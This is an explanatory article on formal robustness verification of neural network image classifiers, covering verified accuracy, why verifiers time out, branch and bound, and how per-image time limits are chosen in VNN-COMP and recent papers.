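# Time limits, timeouts and verified accuracy in neural network robustness verification

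## What is verified accuracy, and why does it need a time limit?

Verifying a neural network's robustness means proving mathematically that small changes to an input cannot change the network's answer. Most of this work is on image classifiers, because changes too small for a person to notice can make an otherwise accurate classifier give a wrong answer. Researchers usually summarize a network's results as its verified accuracy (often called certified accuracy), which is the share of test images for which a program, the verifier, proved robustness within a time limit.

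CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small colour images in ten classes. Each image is 32 pixels wide and 32 high, with a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, so it consists of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 255. Suppose a classifier correctly labels one photograph "frog", and each of its numbers can then change independently by up to 2 in either direction. Papers write this perturbation radius as ε = 2/255 because they rescale pixel values to run from 0 to 1. Whole-number changes alone give up to 5^3072 different images, roughly a 1 followed by 2,147 zeros, which is too many to test. A proof of robustness shows that the classifier labels all of them "frog", along with every image with fractional values in between. The proof does not extend to changes of 3/255, to a rotated frog or to other photographs in the collection.

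### The smallest margin

A classifier computes a score for each class and answers with the class that scores highest. Write f(x, k) for the score of class k on image x, y for the correct class of the original image x₀, and B(x₀, ε) for the set of allowed images, those in which no value differs from x₀ by more than ε. The smallest margin is

m(x₀) = min { f(x, y) − f(x, k) : x in B(x₀, ε), k ≠ y }

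and the classifier is locally robust at x₀ when m(x₀) > 0. The correct class then outscores every rival on every allowed image. Li, Xie and Li (2020), in *SoK*, a survey of the field, give the same condition with a separate minimum for each rival class, all of which have to be positive.

Suppose "frog" leads its nearest rival, "cat", by 3.1 on the original photograph. If the lead is still 0.2 at the worst allowed image, the classifier is robust at that photograph. If the lead falls to −0.1 at any allowed image, that image is a counterexample. Only the sign of the minimum margin matters, so a verifier can save work by not computing its exact value. Any lower bound on m(x₀) above zero proves robustness, and any allowed image with a margin of zero or less disproves it.

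A positive margin also requires the network to classify the original image correctly, because x₀ is in the allowed set. Some definitions of robustness don't require this. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025), for example, compares the network's answer on a perturbed image with its answer on the original, so an image of a frog that the network labels "cat" under every allowed perturbation would count as robust. That image would not count towards verified accuracy, which requires the correct class.

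### What a run can establish

A verifier's run on one image ends with a proof, with a counterexample, or with neither. A run can end undecided because it reached the time limit, ran out of memory or crashed, or because the verifier stopped without an answer. The yearly International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) scores all undecided runs the same. Under the rules in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), a correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, an undecided run earns none, and a wrong answer loses 150 points.

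Some verifiers leave cases undecided however long they run. A small network from Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, shows how this happens. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between −2 and 2, and its output is

−max(0, x₁ + x₂) − max(0, −x₁ − x₂).

The task is to prove that the output always exceeds −5. This is true, since the expression equals −|x₁ + x₂| and never drops below −4. But a verifier that bounds each maximum separately finds that either can be as large as 4, so it can only prove that the output is at least −8, which does not rule out outputs of −5 or below. The bound is loose because this method ignores the fact that the two maxima can never both equal 4 on the same input.

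A verifier of this kind is incomplete, meaning that a property it fails to prove may still be true. A complete verifier would split the problem into the cases x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0 and x₁ + x₂ < 0. In each case, one of the two maxima is zero and the bound is −4, which completes the proof. *Dynamic Algorithm Termination for Branch-and-Bound-based Neural Network Verification* (Kaulen, König and Hoos, 2025) defines complete methods as those that always return a definitive result "given sufficient computational resources". But under a limit of 1,000 seconds, a complete verifier also leaves images undecided, and we can't infer how many from its completeness.

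Most verifiers begin with an attack, a quick search for a counterexample, before attempting the slower proof. The usual attack, projected gradient descent, starts at a random allowed image, repeatedly moves in the direction that increases the classifier's error, and pulls the image back whenever it leaves the allowed radius. If it finds an image that the classifier gets wrong, the classifier is not robust in that case and no proof is needed. Failing to find one doesn't prove robustness, because the search has checked only a handful of points in a space of 3,072 dimensions.

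In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) built networks with counterexamples that attacks are known to miss. They trained 26 networks to give wrong answers at chosen points and right answers nearly everywhere else, then discarded every planted counterexample that a stronger attack could find. That left 206 images with counterexamples that the attacks had missed. These cases show that a failed attack doesn't prove there is no counterexample, but because they are contrived, they don't show how often attacks miss counterexamples in ordinary networks.

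These images also make a good test of the verifiers themselves. A sound verifier never reports a proof where a counterexample exists, but bugs caused several well-known verifiers to do so on these images. One was α,β-CROWN, a complete verifier that runs on graphics processors and is widely used in research in this field. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but a claimed proof usually has to be taken on trust, and every verified accuracy depends on such proofs.

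### From one image to a test set

The quantity that people would like to know is the robust accuracy R, the share of all test images with m(x₀) > 0. It depends on the network, the images and the radius, and there is no clock in its definition. For networks of any practical size it is usually unknown. What an experiment with time limit T per image delivers is three other shares of the same test set:

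- V(T), the verified accuracy: images that the verifier proved robust within the limit.
- F(T): images that the classifier gets wrong without any perturbation, or for which the run produced a counterexample.
- U(T), the unresolved share: images with neither a proof nor a counterexample when the run ends.

Every image falls into exactly one group, so V(T) + F(T) + U(T) = 1. If only the time limit changes, a longer limit can move images from U to V or F, but not back. If the verifier is sound, R lies between V(T) and V(T) + U(T), inclusive.

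Ladner and colleagues include results for six networks that α,β-CROWN checked with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. One is a seven-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, with an ordinary accuracy of 83.54%. Its 10,000 test images divide as follows, with the second and third rows calculated by subtraction.

| Result for the image | Counts towards | Images | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
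| Proof of robustness | V | 6,604 | 66.04% |
| Wrong answer on the original image | F | 1,646 | 16.46% |
| Right answer on the original, but a counterexample exists | F | 1,092 | 10.92% |
| Undecided after 1,000 seconds | U | 658 | 6.58% |

The headline figure for this network is 66.04%. Across the six networks, the unresolved share ranges from 1.32% to 14.33%. It is small for some networks, but for others it is larger than the differences that papers report between training methods.

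### Why the verifier has to stop

The difficulty comes from the network's nonlinear units. Most networks in this research use the ReLU, a unit that passes positive values on unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. In their paper on *Reluplex*, an early verifier, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) argued that it is NP-complete to decide whether a ReLU network has any input in a given range whose output meets given linear conditions. A proposed solution to such a problem is easy to check, but no known algorithm finds one in every case in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, and such an algorithm exists only if P = NP. Their proof translates logical formulas into networks, so a fast verifier could also quickly solve 3-SAT, a classic hard problem of logic.

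Sälzer and Lange (2021) found gaps in the proof, which they describe in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*. One component, meant to force each input close to 0 or 1, also allowed other values. The argument that solutions are easy to check used the input itself as the evidence, without showing that a short enough description of it always exists. Sälzer and Lange instead use a list of which ReLUs pass their value on and which output zero. Once that list is fixed, only a linear program remains, which computers can solve quickly. The result therefore stands, and they also showed that the problem is already hard for networks with a single layer.

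Strictly, the NP-complete question is whether a counterexample exists. Robustness means that none exists, and Wurm (2024), in *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks*, showed that deciding whether a ReLU network is robust under the same kind of per-pixel limit is co-NP-complete. If a network is not robust, there is always a counterexample, which is short evidence that anyone can check. Nobody knows of short evidence for robustness that works in every case, and most complexity theorists doubt that any exists.

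A solver that tries both states of every ReLU faces up to 2^n sub-problems for n ReLUs. Katz and colleagues tested their program on prototype networks for an aircraft collision-avoidance system, which have 300 ReLUs each, and 2^300 is about 2 × 10^90. Actual runs usually need far fewer sub-problems, because many ReLUs don't affect the property being checked. Even so, Ladner and colleagues note that the original verification times on these small networks ranged from seconds to days, and that some runs never finished. Accepting an approximate answer does not avoid this difficulty in general. According to Li and colleagues, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee to certify even a fixed fraction of the radius that a complete verifier could.

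The theory concerns worst cases, so it doesn't predict how long verification will take for a particular image. A run that has lasted an hour may finish in the next minute or not within the computer's lifetime. A researcher might choose to wait for one image, but with 10,000, a few difficult ones would delay the result indefinitely, so each image gets a time limit. VNN-COMP defines a verification task by its network, property and time limit.

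Verification can take a long time even with a limit. The 658 undecided images in the table took 658,000 seconds, or about 183 hours, and added nothing to the verified accuracy. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) reports that verifying the CIFAR-10 networks from just one training method at ε = 2/255 took 1,311 hours with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image.

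Those networks are comparatively easy to verify. *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024) also examined a CIFAR-10 network from adversarial training, the common defence in which a network learns from images that attacks produce. At ε = 2/255, the network still classified 72.41% of test images correctly under strong attack. The verifier had 1,000 seconds for each image and proved none of the first ten robust, and the paper recorded a verified accuracy of approximately zero. Ten images is a small sample. If 20% of the network's images were provable, a sample of ten would still contain none of them about one time in nine. Stopping there is understandable, though, because the rest of the test set would have taken about 84 days of running time if every image that survived the attack had used its full limit.

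Certified training is the main response to this problem, and most of the evidence on time limits concerns networks that it produced. It trains the network on an upper bound for the worst error within the radius, which a fast incomplete verifier computes at every step. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, showed that this works even with a very crude bound, computed by carrying a range of possible values through each layer. The bound is loose on an ordinary network, but training against it changes the weights until it becomes tight. Certified training also lowers accuracy on unperturbed images. At ε = 2/255, the best certified method that Mao and colleagues tested reached a verified accuracy of 64.41% and classified 78.82% of unperturbed images correctly, against 88.67% for the adversarially trained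 network.

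## Why do some images run out of time?

α,β-CROWN and similar verifiers work in stages, starting with the cheapest, and stop as soon as one of them settles the image. An image usually runs out of time in the last stage, branch and bound, where the number of sub-problems can double with every level of the search.

### The stages of a run

A run starts with the attack described above. If the attack finds no counterexample, the lowest margin it reached is still useful as an upper bound on the true minimum.

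The verifier then computes a first lower bound on the margin. Many ReLUs cause no difficulty, because their input stays positive, or stays negative, for every allowed image, and such a ReLU behaves like a simple linear function. The others are unstable, meaning that their input can have either sign. For an unstable ReLU whose input z lies between l < 0 and u > 0, the verifier replaces the bent graph of max(0, z) with two straight lines, one below it and one above:

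αz ≤ max(0, z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), for any α from 0 to 1.

The verifier uses these lines to work backwards through the layers and find a linear function of the pixel values that is a lower bound on the margin. The function's minimum over the allowed images is easy to compute, so this stage is fast, but each unstable ReLU can loosen the bound.

A good choice of α tightens the bound. For example, max(0, z) − z/2 is never negative for z between −1 and 1. Its lower bound is −0.5 with α = 0 or α = 1, and exactly 0 with α = 0.5. α,β-CROWN adjusts the slopes of all unstable ReLUs in a third stage, which is where the α in its name comes from. Kaulen and colleagues note in their paper on stopping runs early that another verifier, VeriNet, skips this stage.

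If the bound is still negative, branch and bound begins. The verifier picks an unstable ReLU and splits the problem into one sub-problem where the ReLU is on (its input is at least zero) and one where it is off (its input is at most zero). Neither sub-problem needs the two approximating lines for that ReLU, so the bounds usually improve. As Zhou, Brix and colleagues (2024) explain in *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes*, the verifier closes each sub-problem that has a positive bound and splits the rest again. The image is proved robust once every sub-problem is closed. Once all the unstable ReLUs in a sub-problem have been split, the sub-problem is linear, so if its bound is still negative, the verifier can construct a counterexample from it.

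A verifier can also split the range of a pixel instead of a ReLU. Bunel and colleagues found this highly effective for small networks with few inputs, but often inadequate for large ones.

### A proof with two splits

Suppose that only two pixels can change, by x₁ and x₂, each between −1 and 1, and that the margin is

m = 2.5 − max(0, x₁ + x₂) − max(0, x₁ − x₂).

The margin's true minimum is 0.5, reached whenever x₁ = 1, so the classifier is robust here and an attack will find nothing. Both ReLUs have inputs between −2 and 2, so both are unstable. Bounding each ReLU separately by 2, the crudest method, gives m ≥ 2.5 − 4 = −1.5. The straight lines give upper limits of (x₁ + x₂ + 2)/2 and (x₁ − x₂ + 2)/2, which add up to x₁ + 2, so m ≥ 0.5 − x₁ ≥ −0.5. Adjusting α can't improve this bound, because both ReLUs are subtracted, so only the upper lines matter. Since the bound is still negative,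 the verifier has to split.

| Sub-problem | Lower bound on the margin | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| No splits | −0.5 | Split the first ReLU |
| First ReLU off | 0.5 | Closed |
| First ReLU on | −0.5 | Split the second ReLU |
| First on, second off | 0.5 | Closed |
| Both on | 0.5 | Closed |

With both ReLUs on, for example, the margin is 2.5 − (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) = 2.5 − 2x₁, which is at least 0.5. The proof needed two splits and ended with three closed branches. A full tree over two ReLUs has four, but the branch with the first ReLU off closed without a second split. The first split did not improve the bound on the other branch, so that branch had to be split again.

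### How fast the search grows

A full tree of depth k has 2^k leaves, so each extra level doubles the work. If a verifier handles leaves at a constant rate, ten times as much time adds about 3.3 levels (log₂ 10). A hypothetical verifier that handles 1,000 leaves per second would cover a full tree of about 20 levels in 1,000 seconds and about 23 levels in 10,000 seconds. The maximum depth equals the number of unstable ReLUs, which is often in the hundreds even for small image classifiers. So most proofs that finish do so because branches close long before the maximum depth.

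Real trees are uneven, so the calculation is only a guide. One branch may close after three splits while its neighbour needs thirty. The number of splits depends heavily on which ReLU the verifier splits first, and Bunel and colleagues rank the candidates by a quick estimate of how much each split would raise the lower bound. If a verifier has proved the case in which two particular ReLUs are both off, it can also rule out that combination everywhere else in the tree. Zhou, Brix and colleagues added such constraints to α,β-CROWN. The rate can also change during a run, as Kaulen and colleagues observed with Oval, a verifier that took substantially longer over each batch of sub-problems later on.

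### What makes an image hard

A small margin is the simplest cause. If we replace the 2.5 in the example with a constant c, the true minimum becomes c − 2. If c is above 4, the crudest bound alone proves robustness. Between 3 and 4 the proof needs the straight lines, and between 2 and 3 it needs splits as well. At 2 or below there is a counterexample. The ReLUs and the looseness of their bounds are the same in all four cases, and only the margin changes.

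Loose bounds and unstable ReLUs are the other main causes. They are closely linked because each unstable ReLU adds some error to the bound, and later layers can magnify it. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) gives early measurements on MNIST, a dataset of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. The verifier was a general-purpose optimization solver that represented the state of each unstable ReLU as a variable equal to 0 or 1. The table shows averages per image for four of the networks at a radius of 0.1. "Rivals ruled out" is the number of the nine wrong classes that the verifier could eliminate.

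| Network | ReLUs | Unstable ReLUs | Rivals ruled out | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional, certified training | 4,804 | 121 | 6.6 | 3.5 s |
| Same architecture, adversarial training | 4,804 | 546 | 3.1 | 135.7 s |
| Larger convolutional, certified training | 48,064 | 312 | 6.9 | 46.3 s |
| Fully connected, another certified method | 500 | 298 | 0 | 312.4 s |

The first two networks are the same size, but the one with more unstable ReLUs took almost 40 times as long. The last two have similar numbers of unstable ReLUs, but the one with about a hundredth as many ReLUs in total took nearly seven times as long. In that network, the verifier could not rule out any rival class in advance. Neither a network's size nor its number of unstable ReLUs is enough to predict the time. Kaulen and colleagues also found that the number of unstable ReLUs added little to their predictions of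 timeouts with α,β-CROWN. They suggest this is because runs reach the time limit long before exploring the complete tree.

The radius also affects how hard an image is to verify. A larger radius widens the range of every ReLU's input, which makes more ReLUs unstable and loosens the bounds. It also lowers the true minimum margin until the image is no longer robust, and at a still larger radius, an attack easily finds a counterexample. The hardest radii are between the small ones, where verification is easy, and the large ones, where an attack easily succeeds. To make the tasks in the VNN-COMP benchmark oval21 difficult, its organizers searched for a radius for each image at which both attacks and incomplete verifiers fail.

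Robust images can run out of time because the verifier has to close every branch, but non-robust images can also run out of time. At least one of their branches contains a counterexample, so its lower bound can never become positive, and the run has to continue until the verifier finds a counterexample or has split that branch completely. Because the first attack can miss counterexamples, some verifiers keep attacking during the search. VeriNet, for instance, starts a new local search from each candidate that its approximate version of the network produces. If the time limit arrives first, the result is "undecided" for robust and non-robust images alike, so we can't tell from the share of undecided images how many are robust.

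### Timeouts on networks that are robust by design

In *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by building 225 verification tasks that they knew in advance to be robust. A timeout on any of them can only mean that the verifier failed to prove a true robustness claim.

They used nine constructions, each aimed at a different difficulty. In one, the inputs to each pair of ReLUs always add up to the same positive number, so at least one ReLU in each pair is on for every input. The score of the correct class depends on the larger output of each pair and always stays above zero, while all other classes score exactly zero. A verifier that treats the ReLUs separately has to allow for both being off, which cannot happen, so its first bound is too loose. In another, they computed the exact radius at which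 a small network's answer changes and set the task's radius just below it, which leaves a very small margin.

The label is less certain for 22 of the tasks, which use polynomial units instead of ReLUs. The researchers checked these tasks by searching numerically for points on the decision boundary from 50 random starting points, which gives strong evidence but not a proof.

The time limit was 600 seconds per task, or 360 seconds for the polynomial networks. α,β-CROWN proved 193 of the 225 tasks and left 32 undecided, 6 of them for polynomial networks. Twelve of the other 26 came from the construction with the radius set close to the exact one. The remaining four verifiers proved between 102 and 188 tasks, partly because some of them could not process every type of network. Three of these four also reported counterexamples for robust tasks, eight in all, and the researchers attributed many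 of these errors to numerical tolerances. All five verifiers ran on a server with 32 CPU cores, but α,β-CROWN normally uses a GPU and might have finished more tasks with one.

A task that is hard for one verifier can be easy for another. The verifier PyRAT proved all 14 tasks with paired ReLUs in an average of 21 seconds, while α,β-CROWN proved 13 and Marabou only 2.

The paper also proposes five measures of difficulty that don't depend on any particular verifier. The last column gives their values for the two-pixel example above, calculated from a large, even sample of allowed inputs.

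| Measure | Definition | Two-pixel example |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest sampled margin | Lowest margin among sampled inputs | 0.5 |
| Relative gap | Distance from that margin down to the crudest lower bound, divided by the margin | (0.5 + 1.5)/0.5 = 4 |
| Unstable fraction | Share of nonlinear units that are unstable | 100% |
| Local complexity | Logarithm of the number of distinct gradients of the margin in the sample | log 4 ≈ 1.4 |
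| Effective dimension | Roughly how many inputs the margin is sensitive to at once, averaged over the sample | 1.25 |

The effective dimension is the square of the sum of the gradient's absolute entries, divided by the sum of their squares. For a CIFAR-10 image, it equals 1 if the margin responds to a single value and 3,072 if it responds equally to every value.

The researchers computed these measures for their own tasks and for 120 tasks from two VNN-COMP benchmarks, MNIST_fc and oval21, which had a 360-second time limit and no known answers. They found that timeouts can depend on how the measures combine. For example, a high unstable fraction had little effect on the timeout rate when the effective dimension was small. In MNIST_fc, the last 16 tasks had relative gaps of at least 200,000, several orders of magnitude above the others, and Troxell and colleagues think loose bounds are the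 main obstacle there. In oval21, they point to seven tasks that were each proved by at most two of the five verifiers. These tasks all had effective dimensions above 1,000, more than twice the highest value in MNIST_fc.

These correlations come from small groups of tasks, but one of the constructions gives more direct evidence about loose bounds. Its networks have an effective dimension of about zero and only one distinct gradient in the sample, so they are simple by those two measures. Verifiers still slowed down or timed out as the relative gap grew.

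A separate experiment with α,β-CROWN on the polynomial networks varied one property at a time, with five tasks per setting and a limit of 300 seconds. Increasing the number of inputs from 50 to 300, or hidden units from 50 to 500, made no difference, and α,β-CROWN proved every task in 6 to 9 seconds on average. Raising the degree of the polynomial, which makes the decision boundary more complicated, did make a difference, as did moving the edge of the allowed set closer to a known point on the boundary.

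| Setting | Proved | Timeouts | Mean time when proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degree 16 | 5 | 0 | 8.0 s |
| Degree 18 | 4 | 1 | 8.5 s |
| Degree 20 | 3 | 2 | 9.5 s |
| Degree 22 | 2 | 3 | 8.9 s |
| Degree 10, distance to the boundary point 0.005 | 5 | 0 | 7.9 s |
| Degree 10, distance 0.001 | 4 | 1 | 6.6 s |
| Degree 10, distance 0.0001 | 1 | 4 | 7.9 s |

As the tasks got harder, more runs failed to finish, but the successful ones took about as long as before. The counts are rough because each setting had only five tasks. Still, a gradual slowdown would have produced some proofs that took 50 or 100 seconds, and the averages are too low to include any.

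### How long runs take on image classifiers

Ordinary image classifiers often show a similar split. In *Automated machine learning for neural network verification*, a doctoral thesis from Leiden, König (2025) ran eight verifiers on 79 MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, with 100 images per network and a limit of 3,600 seconds per image. At a radius of 0.012 (about 3/255), at least one of the three GPU verifiers settled 2,308 of the 2,500 images for MNIST networks with ordinary ReLU layers. α,β-CROWN settled 2,247 of these. Its mean time over the 2,308 images was 96 seconds, with each unsettled image counted as 3,600 seconds. The 61 unsettled images account for 95 of those 96 seconds, and the images it settled took about one second each on average.

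Some of the failures came from errors or a lack of memory rather than the time limit. α,β-CROWN left 253 of the 2,500 images unsettled. Of those runs, 251 ended in errors, such as from unsupported network structures, and two reached the time limit. The CPU verifier nnenum failed on 746 images because it ran out of its 3 gigabytes of memory. With 30 gigabytes, it settled 79 of them and timed out on the other 667.

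The quick results on CIFAR-10 are easy to misread because most of them were counterexamples. For the corresponding group of CIFAR-10 networks, the GPU verifiers together settled 2,364 of 2,500 images, but proved robustness for only 102. On MNIST, they produced 2,180 proofs and 128 counterexamples.

Kaulen and colleagues give solved counts and total running times for several benchmarks, with a limit of 600 seconds and an H100 GPU for each run. The table's last column is calculated from their figures for α,β-CROWN, assuming that every unsolved run used its full 600 seconds. If some stopped earlier, the solved runs took somewhat longer than shown.

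| Benchmark | Runs | Solved | Total time | Mean time of a solved run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected ("5 100") | 960 | 868 | 31.4 h | 67 s |
| CIFAR-10, small residual network | 703 | 619 | 15.2 h | 7 s |
| CIFAR-10, Marabou | 500 | 193 | 51.7 h | 11 s |
| CIFAR-10, oval21 | 500 | 210 | 50.5 h | 37 s |
| CIFAR-10, vision transformer | 500 | 251 | 41.9 h | 5 s |
| CIFAR-100, residual network | 500 | 361 | 24.7 h | 16 s |
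| Tiny ImageNet, residual network | 500 | 421 | 14.6 h | 13 s |

The transformer, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet benchmarks leave out images that an attack or an incomplete verifier can settle, so their short average times don't come from trivially easy cases. An average can hide a few long runs, but two other benchmarks also have counts of instances solved within ten seconds. Kaulen and colleagues describe the instances in the Marabou benchmark as mostly "either solved very quickly or not at all". Each of the three verifiers solved only 11 to 15 of its 500 instances after the first ten seconds. On a large convolutional network for MNIST, α,β-CROWN solved 918 of 929 images, 917 of them within ten seconds.

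The growth calculation helps to explain this. Going from 10 to 600 seconds multiplies the time by 60, which adds only about six levels to a full tree. An image is proved between 10 and 600 seconds only if its search needs those extra levels, and images differ in difficulty by far more than six levels.

The fully connected MNIST network is an exception, with a mean of 67 seconds per solved run. On this network, α,β-CROWN spent up to 240 seconds at the start of each run tightening its bounds with a slower optimization method, so many proofs took longer. The distribution of run times can therefore vary considerably between networks, even with the same verifier and GPU.

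On easy tasks, few queries time out even when the limit is short. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) used α,β-CROWN to check whether small parts of a network behave like the whole network when the input changes slightly. With 45 seconds of branch and bound per query, about 1% of queries timed out on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and 5% on TaxiNet, an aircraft-taxiing task that was run without a GPU.

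## How is the time limit per image chosen?

Researchers usually choose a time limit by dividing their available computing time among the images or by reusing a limit from earlier work. Many papers don't explain their choice. The limits in VNN-COMP are easier to follow because the rules fix a total time for each benchmark and let the benchmark's proposer divide that time.

### Six hours per benchmark

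A VNN-COMP benchmark is a set of related instances, and whoever proposes it also sets the time limit for each instance. The limits can differ within a benchmark, but they may not add up to more than six hours. Ladner and colleagues give the examples of six instances with an hour each and 100 instances with 3.6 minutes each. The previous year's competition had the same rule, as Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*.

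The ACAS Xu benchmark uses the collision-avoidance networks that Katz and colleagues verified. It checks four properties on each of 45 networks and six more properties on one network each, which makes 186 instances. Dividing six hours (21,600 seconds) by 186 gives just over 116, so each instance gets 116 seconds. The traffic-sign benchmark has three networks, three images per network and five perturbation radii per image, which makes 45 instances. Dividing six hours by 45 gives each instance 480 seconds.

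For these two benchmarks, the number of instances was chosen first, and the total time was divided by it to get the limit. The limit can also be chosen first. In safeNLP, a benchmark for sentence classifiers, each instance gets 20 seconds, and 1,080 instances were randomly selected to fit the time available. For TLLVerifyBench, which tests networks with a special lattice structure, a program takes the time limit as input and includes as many networks as fit in six hours.

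The table shows how differently proposers have used the allowance. Limits marked "average" come from dividing the sum by the number of instances.

| Benchmark | Instances | Limit per instance | Sum of limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| safeNLP | 1,080 | 20 s | 6.0 h |
| CIFAR-100 | 200 | 100 s | 5.6 h |
| Tiny ImageNet | 200 | 100 s | 5.6 h |
| ACAS Xu | 186 | 116 s | 6.0 h |
| Traffic signs | 45 | 480 s | 6.0 h |
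| VGGNet16 | 18 | 1,200 s (average) | 6.0 h |
| Collins Aerospace | 6 | 3,600 s (average) | 6.0 h |
| ml4acopf | 69 | 600 s (average) | 11.5 h |
| LinearizeNN | 60 | 900 s (average) | 15.0 h |

The last two benchmarks exceed the six-hour cap. ml4acopf checks networks that predict power flows in an electricity grid, and LinearizeNN compares an aircraft-taxiing controller with a simpler linear model. To comply, their average time limits would have to fall to 313 and 360 seconds, respectively. Ladner and colleagues don't explain the excess in the rules or the benchmark descriptions. Judging by their full names, both benchmarks date from 2024, but their age doesn't explain much, because the cap already applied in 2025 and the older VGGNet16 complies with it.

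Some proposers also considered how long verification takes. The Relusplitter benchmark takes networks from older benchmarks and rewrites them so that they compute the same function with more unstable ReLUs. Its proposers shortened the limits for the original networks based on earlier results, and gave the rewritten networks three times as long. The CORA benchmark's proposers chose a short limit to encourage fast verification. Its 180 instances get 30 seconds each on average and use only an hour and a half of the allowance.

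A total limit of six hours can be far too short for a benchmark's instances. In 2026, Konstantin Kaulen proposed a benchmark made from the six networks that α,β-CROWN had checked with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. He grouped the images by how long those runs had taken and sampled from each group: 12 images that took up to 10 seconds, 12 that took 10 to 100 seconds, 18 that took 100 to 1,000 seconds, and 18 that timed out. Six hours divided among these 60 instances is an average of 360 seconds each. Unless a verifier is much faster than α,β-CROWN was in the original runs, it will leave most of the 18 timed-out images undecided, along with some of those that took more than 100 seconds.

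The limit matters in the competition because it is the only way speed affects the score. Since 2025, fast answers have earned no bonus, so a proof found after one second earns the same 10 points as one found just before the limit.

Ladner and colleagues don't say why the cap is six hours, but cost is a likely reason. The organizers run every verifier on rented Amazon servers and describe the financial cost as high, and two companies paid for the computing in 2026. The limits of all 30 benchmarks add up to 147.5 hours, so each of the 13 participating verifiers would run for about six days if it entered every benchmark and always reached the limit.

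### Limits in recent papers

Outside the competition there is no common cap, and limits vary widely. Two papers from 2026 have limits well above most in VNN-COMP. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) combined certified training with imitation of an adversarially trained "teacher" network, and allowed 1,000 seconds per image. *FocusBranch* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) verified robustness against changes to a few pixels, and allowed 1,800 seconds for most networks. The table compares these with other limits in recent work.

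| Source | Task | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* | Comparing parts of a network with the whole, on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and TaxiNet | 45 s of branch and bound |
| Ladner and colleagues | CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet benchmarks | 100 s |
| Troxell and colleagues | Tasks built to be robust | 600 s, or 360 s for polynomial networks |
| Kaulen and colleagues | Certified training on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet | 1,000 s |
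| Melis and colleagues | Certified training on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet | 1,000 s, with at most 400 s of branch and bound |
| Deng and colleagues | Changes to a few pixels, on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 | 1,800 s, or 3,600 s for the largest network |
| König | Eight verifiers on MNIST and CIFAR-10 | 3,600 s |

The longest limit is 80 times the shortest. The extra time adds only about six levels to a full search tree, but it makes a large difference to the total computing time.

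Precedent probably explains why 1,000 seconds is so common in certified training. Mao and colleagues used it in *CTBENCH*, a comparison of training methods and a shared code library. Melis and colleagues built their method on that library, ran the verifier through it, and compared their verified accuracies with those Mao and colleagues had published. A different overall limit would have made the comparison harder to interpret. But precedent doesn't show that 1,000 seconds is long enough for a new network, or that a shorter limit would have been too short.

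In their comparison of certified training methods, Kaulen and colleagues note that thorough evaluation already needs so much computing that only well-equipped groups may be able to do it. They want the field to aim for networks that take little computing to verify, instead of using ever longer limits to prove a few more images robust.

Deng and colleagues had reason to allow more time. Most work in this field lets every pixel change by a small amount, but they let only a few pixels change, each to any value, and ε is the number of pixels that may change. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so there are about 2.4 × 10^12 ways to choose five of them. Their verifier groups these choices into sets, tries to prove each set safe, and splits the sets it can't prove. On the largest network, which has 34,688 neurons, it proved eight of nine candidate images robust against changes to three pixels and took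 793 seconds on average, so a limit of 100 seconds would have been of little use.

The time limits that Deng and colleagues set are short for this problem. CoVerD, an earlier verifier for few-pixel changes, had five hours per image in its original evaluation. Deng and colleagues tested 3,189 combinations of network, image and number of pixels, which could take at most about 1,600 hours under their limits. With five hours per combination, the maximum would be 15,945 hours, or nearly two years, and they also had to run other verifiers for comparison. They saved more time by using only ten images for the largest network, compared with 100 for most of the others.

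One group of researchers could not run a competing verifier on their CIFAR-10 network, so they took its results from an earlier paper and reclassified every proof that had taken more than 1,800 seconds as a timeout. They could do this because the earlier paper reported the time of each run. Such times are enough to work out the results under a shorter limit, at least on the original machine, but a longer limit requires running the verifier again.

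A single number can also hide a second, shorter limit. Melis and colleagues run an attack and three incomplete methods before branch and bound. The whole process may take 1,000 seconds, but branch and bound may take only 400. If the earlier stages use s seconds, the search gets

min(400, 1,000 − s) seconds.

Branch and bound has its own limit of 400 seconds, so if the earlier stages take 30 seconds, the verifier abandons an unsettled image after 430 seconds, although the limit for the image is 1,000. The overall limit shortens the search only if the earlier stages take more than 600 seconds. The 45 seconds in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* is also a limit on branch and bound, so a whole query can take longer. The time spent searching on the hardest images may therefore differ greatly between two papers that both report a limit of 1,000 seconds.

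### What a limit costs

Let tᵢ be the time that the verifier would need to finish image i if nobody stopped it. With n images and a limit of T, the total running time is

C(T) = min(t₁, T) + min(t₂, T) + … + min(tₙ, T).

In the worst case, every run reaches the time limit T, and verifying n images takes nT in total. For 10,000 images and a limit of 1,000 seconds, that is 10 million seconds, or about 116 days on one machine. Using several machines shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total amount of computing.

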